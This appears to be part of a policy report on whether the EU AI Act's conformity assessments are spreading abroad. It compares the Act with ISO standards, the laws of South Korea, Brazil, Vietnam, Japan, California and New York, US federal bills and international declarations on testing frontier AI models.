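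| Monitoring | Performance figures and complaints | A plan for each tool after sale, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| Documents | Version control and archives | A strategy for meeting each legal requirement, and technical documentation that the company keeps for ten years |

The hardest part is that the company has less discretion under Article 17 than under ISO/IEC 42001. Under the ISO standard, it chooses which activities the certificate covers and may leave out a listed control if it gives a reason. It might have certified only its Toronto development team and left out the office that handles European customers. Under Article 17, it must cover every listed element for each high-risk system it sells, although a small provider may use simpler procedures.

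If the company discovers that an update made the tool reject applicants because of their age, in breach of EU equality law, its ISO procedure may require staff to correct the fault and inform customers. The EU Act also requires the company to report this as a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of learning about it.

Testing companies already sell help with this transition. SGS's *EN 18286* (2026) advertises training, technical advice and "gap assessments", which compare a company's procedures with the standard.

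Closing every gap in the table would fix only the company's procedures, and the tool itself would still need testing. A provider with customers worldwide may reasonably want both ISO/IEC 42001 for buyers and EN 18286 for European authorities.

### How South Korea borrowed the structure

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before most of the EU's high-risk rules. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as modelled on the EU Act "with reduced stringency". Unlike the EU, Korea had no single market to harmonise. Park attributes its choice of the EU model to a ministry that wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI, and to pressure from citizens' groups. The Korean Act took the term for its main category, "high-impact AI", from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025.

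The category resembles the EU's Annex III. It includes recruitment, and the translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also lists student assessment in schools. The Toronto company would have to manage risks, explain the tool's results and main criteria, provide for human oversight and keep documents, much as it would in Europe.

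South Korea's assessment requirement is much weaker than the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company must only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it puts high-impact AI into a product. The law has no equivalent of the EU's mandatory conformity assessment or CE mark. Companies that sell to public buyers do have some incentive to carry out an impact assessment, because those buyers must give priority to products that have had one, according to Chambers' legal guide *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. A company that sells only to private employers doesn't have this incentive.

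Korea then loosened the law through a decree and guidelines. Park argues that the law originally aimed to protect the people an AI system affects, such as job applicants, but the revised rules mainly require developers to protect their "users", who can include the employer that bought the tool. This is odd because an employer often has more control than the developer over how the tool affects applicants. Park reports that a presidential council has called for amendments to correct such flaws.

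For advanced models, Korea is closer to the United States. Its special duties start at 10^26 operations of training computation, ten times the EU threshold. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example exceeds the EU threshold, but would need about 42 trillion training tokens, instead of 15 trillion, to reach the Korean one. A model must also meet other criteria, which according to the US government's International Trade Administration include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

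### Assessment duties in other laws

Other governments have borrowed different amounts from Europe, and some nothing at all:

| Law or bill | What it requires | Relation to the EU model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk management and documentation; efforts to assess impact on rights | Follows the structure, with a weaker assessment |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Impact assessment of high-risk systems | Follows the risk categories, with a different assessment |
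| Japan, AI promotion act of 2025 | No assessment before sale | Rejects binding product rules |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and risk assessments for advanced models | Developed separately, but resembles the Code of Practice |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports for advanced models | Close to California's law |
| US federal proposals | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | Developed separately; stricter than the EU before release |

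**Brazil.** The Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024, and it was still in the Chamber of Deputies when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described it on 5 November. The Senate's version requires the developer or user of a high-risk system to assess its effects on people's rights and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets. A rejected applicant could learn more from these conclusions than from the EU's confidential technical file. But an impact assessment identifies the harm a system may do and ways to reduce it, and doesn't have to end with a declaration that the system meets a list of technical requirements.

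Alongside its product procedure, the EU requires a similar assessment under Article 27. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI, such as public bodies, must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. According to Uuk, the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Brazil may find that template easier to reuse than a notified body's certificate, because it fits an assessment already in the Brazilian bill.

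Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, borrowed more of the EU's procedure for assessing products than Korea's did. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, and the government can require outside certification for listed types. Vietnam is therefore a better test than Korea of whether the European method can spread, though it still has to build the institutions to run it.

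Japan promotes AI through government guidance and cooperation with companies, without penalties. Its law creates no conformity assessment for the Toronto company to carry out. Park groups Japan with Britain, India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, which prefer rules for particular sectors or uses. He also includes China, although it has its own binding rules, which require some providers of public chatbots to complete a security assessment.

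**California and New York.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, which the law doesn't require them to use. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It is uncertain how far the EU Act applies to such internal use. New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

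The resemblance between California's law and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't prove that California copied the Code. Leading companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, and both sets of rules built on that practice. Some of the same people were also involved, including Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Code's Transparency chapter and was a lead writer of the 2025 expert report that informed California's law.

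Three federal proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to the news outlet Transformer in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations and let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, neither of which the EU requires. If one of these proposals passed, companies might treat the American evaluation as the main one and adapt its results for the EU.

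### What companies do outside Europe

A general-purpose model is a good candidate for Bradford's Brussels effect because training and testing a separate version for Europe would be expensive. When a signatory of the Code tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge, the result is just as relevant in Canada. The company can still treat countries differently, for instance by adding a filter only in Europe or releasing the model there later. The AI Office also receives a confidential report that Canadian officials may never see.

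It is hard to tell how much of the testing is due to the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, almost two years before the Code was finished. The Code turned company practice into commitments, so some of the influence went from American companies to the EU. California has also required frameworks since January 2026, which makes the Code's effect even harder to isolate.

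Better evidence would come from a practice that only the Code prescribes, such as allowing 20 business days for testing. If companies began doing this for models they never released in Europe, the Code would be a likely cause. No public data show whether they do.

There is more evidence of companies holding products back from Europe:

- **Google** opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority.
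- **Meta** announced in 2024 that it would withhold its models that process images as well as text, citing Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU.
- **Apple** launched its AI features on iPhones in October 2024, but not on those in the EU until the following spring. It blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms.
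- **OpenAI** released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU in February 2025.

These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because the known disputes mostly concerned privacy and competition law and the Act's duties for models hadn't yet taken effect. But they show that a company can avoid a European rule for a while without leaving the market for good. Three of the four products arrived within about six months, so the companies evidently still wanted European customers. Meta's exclusion differed because it covered a model that others could download and build on. European firms lost a free component, which probably cost Meta less than losing paying customers would have.

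It is too early to tell whether European conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems will spread to other countries. A hiring company, for example, has no legal reason to finish one before December 2027, let alone apply the same procedure elsewhere.

### How the forecasts have held up

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's rules would spread, both through companies and through foreign laws. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules elsewhere. Much depended on how early in development a company would have to split its product into two versions. If European law affects how the Toronto company collects training data, keeping two versions means running separate projects from the start, so a single version may be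 cheaper. If the law only requires a notice to applicants, the company can add the notice to its European version at the end.

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about foreign laws looks fairly accurate. Korea, Vietnam and Brazil have all borrowed from Europe, but only in part. Their forecast about companies can't be judged yet, because the high-risk rules it concerned have been postponed. They also wrote before ChatGPT appeared and before lawmakers had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, which are now the part of the Act that companies deal with most.

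In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that a law built on product safety gives only limited protection to values such as fundamental rights. Countries that copied the Act could copy that weakness, and the EU could end up with less influence over AI policy elsewhere. Korea gives this some support, since its law adopted risk categories and duties for developers but neglected job applicants. However, Korean officials made that change themselves, and Brazil's lawmakers combined similar categories with stronger rights for individuals. Countries can evidently borrow the EU's structure and choose a different level of protection.

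In a later account, Park advises countries that want a lighter version of the EU Act to use international industry standards for flexibility, rather than vague legal duties. A government following this advice would have more reason to refer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to EN 18286, which serves one European law. Europe could then influence the wording of foreign laws while ISO supplied the assessment method.

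The 2026 delay makes that more likely. A ministry drafting an AI law this year has the Act's text to copy, but no finished product standards to copy or years of certificates to learn from. The New York Times, as Uuk summarises it, concluded that the Act had gone from blueprint to cautionary tale. That may be too harsh, since data protection laws spread for years while European certification barely existed, and a government may prefer a postponed deadline to a rule nobody can follow. But the data protection precedent shows only that legal texts can spread without working assessments, and gives no reason to expect the assessments to follow.

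### Negotiating a shared method

The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and Trump has dismissed the risk that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax". In the same week of September, a group of other governments asked for more oversight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Norway and Finland led the call, which had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission when the President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to the model. It also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification".

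Twelve of the 20 countries are outside the EU, including Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They support assessing advanced models, but the text doesn't mention the EU Act or call for countries to adopt its methods. It also goes further than the Act, which sometimes lets a provider release a model without an outside evaluation. The United States and China are missing, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out, and so are South Korea, Japan and Brazil. Without the countries where most of the leading developers are based, a new institution could write standards but would struggle to inspect the most important models.

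Some of those developers signed a second declaration on 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with six governments. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to set up a shared public collection, which could include testing tools and results.

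If they do this, an official in Nairobi could compare two companies' cyber tests without seeing the reports either company sends to the AI Office. The EU's Code could supply part of the framework, since all four companies have signed it. However, the declaration lists work by the G7, the UN and the Seoul summit as its groundwork, but not the EU Act.

Canada also wants a "Technology Stability Board" for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that one was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms, and national authorities decide how to apply them. A similar board for AI could spread European methods if other members agreed to them,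 but the EU would have to negotiate instead of relying on the size of its market.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement more likely, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time. The federal proposals suggest that a more willing Congress might want its own strict evaluations rather than European ones.

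### Five signs of a global reference

If European assessments were becoming a global reference, it should be visible in five places:

| Sign | What would count | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates accepted abroad | A treaty or foreign law that accepts a notified body's certificate for AI | No; no agreement appears to cover the AI Act |
| European standards become ISO standards | ISO adopts a text first written for the Act | No; most of the texts are still drafts |
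| Foreign laws cite European standards | A country outside the EEA names EN 18286 or a later standard as a way to comply | No known case; Korea borrowed legal categories only |
| Companies use the methods worldwide | Providers follow steps specific to the Code or the Act where no law requires them | Unclear for models; too early for high-risk systems |
| National AI institutes share evaluation methods | Institutes run the same tests and accept one another's results | Early progress, with the EU as one participant among several |

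The second sign is easy to misread because CEN's membership rules require members outside the EU to publish EN 18286 too. BSI, for example, sells it as a British standard. Its appearance in these members' catalogues is therefore not evidence that their governments or companies want it. For now, international standards also influence European ones. The main European draft on logging relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international text that Europe is adopting.

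The fifth sign is the most encouraging, though it has the least to do with Europe. The international network of AI institutes includes the United States, Japan and South Korea as well as the EU, and its members can work together without agreeing on a law. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on a Llama model to see how much small differences in set-up changed the results. According to the Paris declaration, the network is expected to help make evaluations more comparable. If the AI Office could repeat a Japanese institute's test and get a consistent result, each would have a reason to trust the other's next result, much as a regulator in Seoul can trust a chemical study from India.
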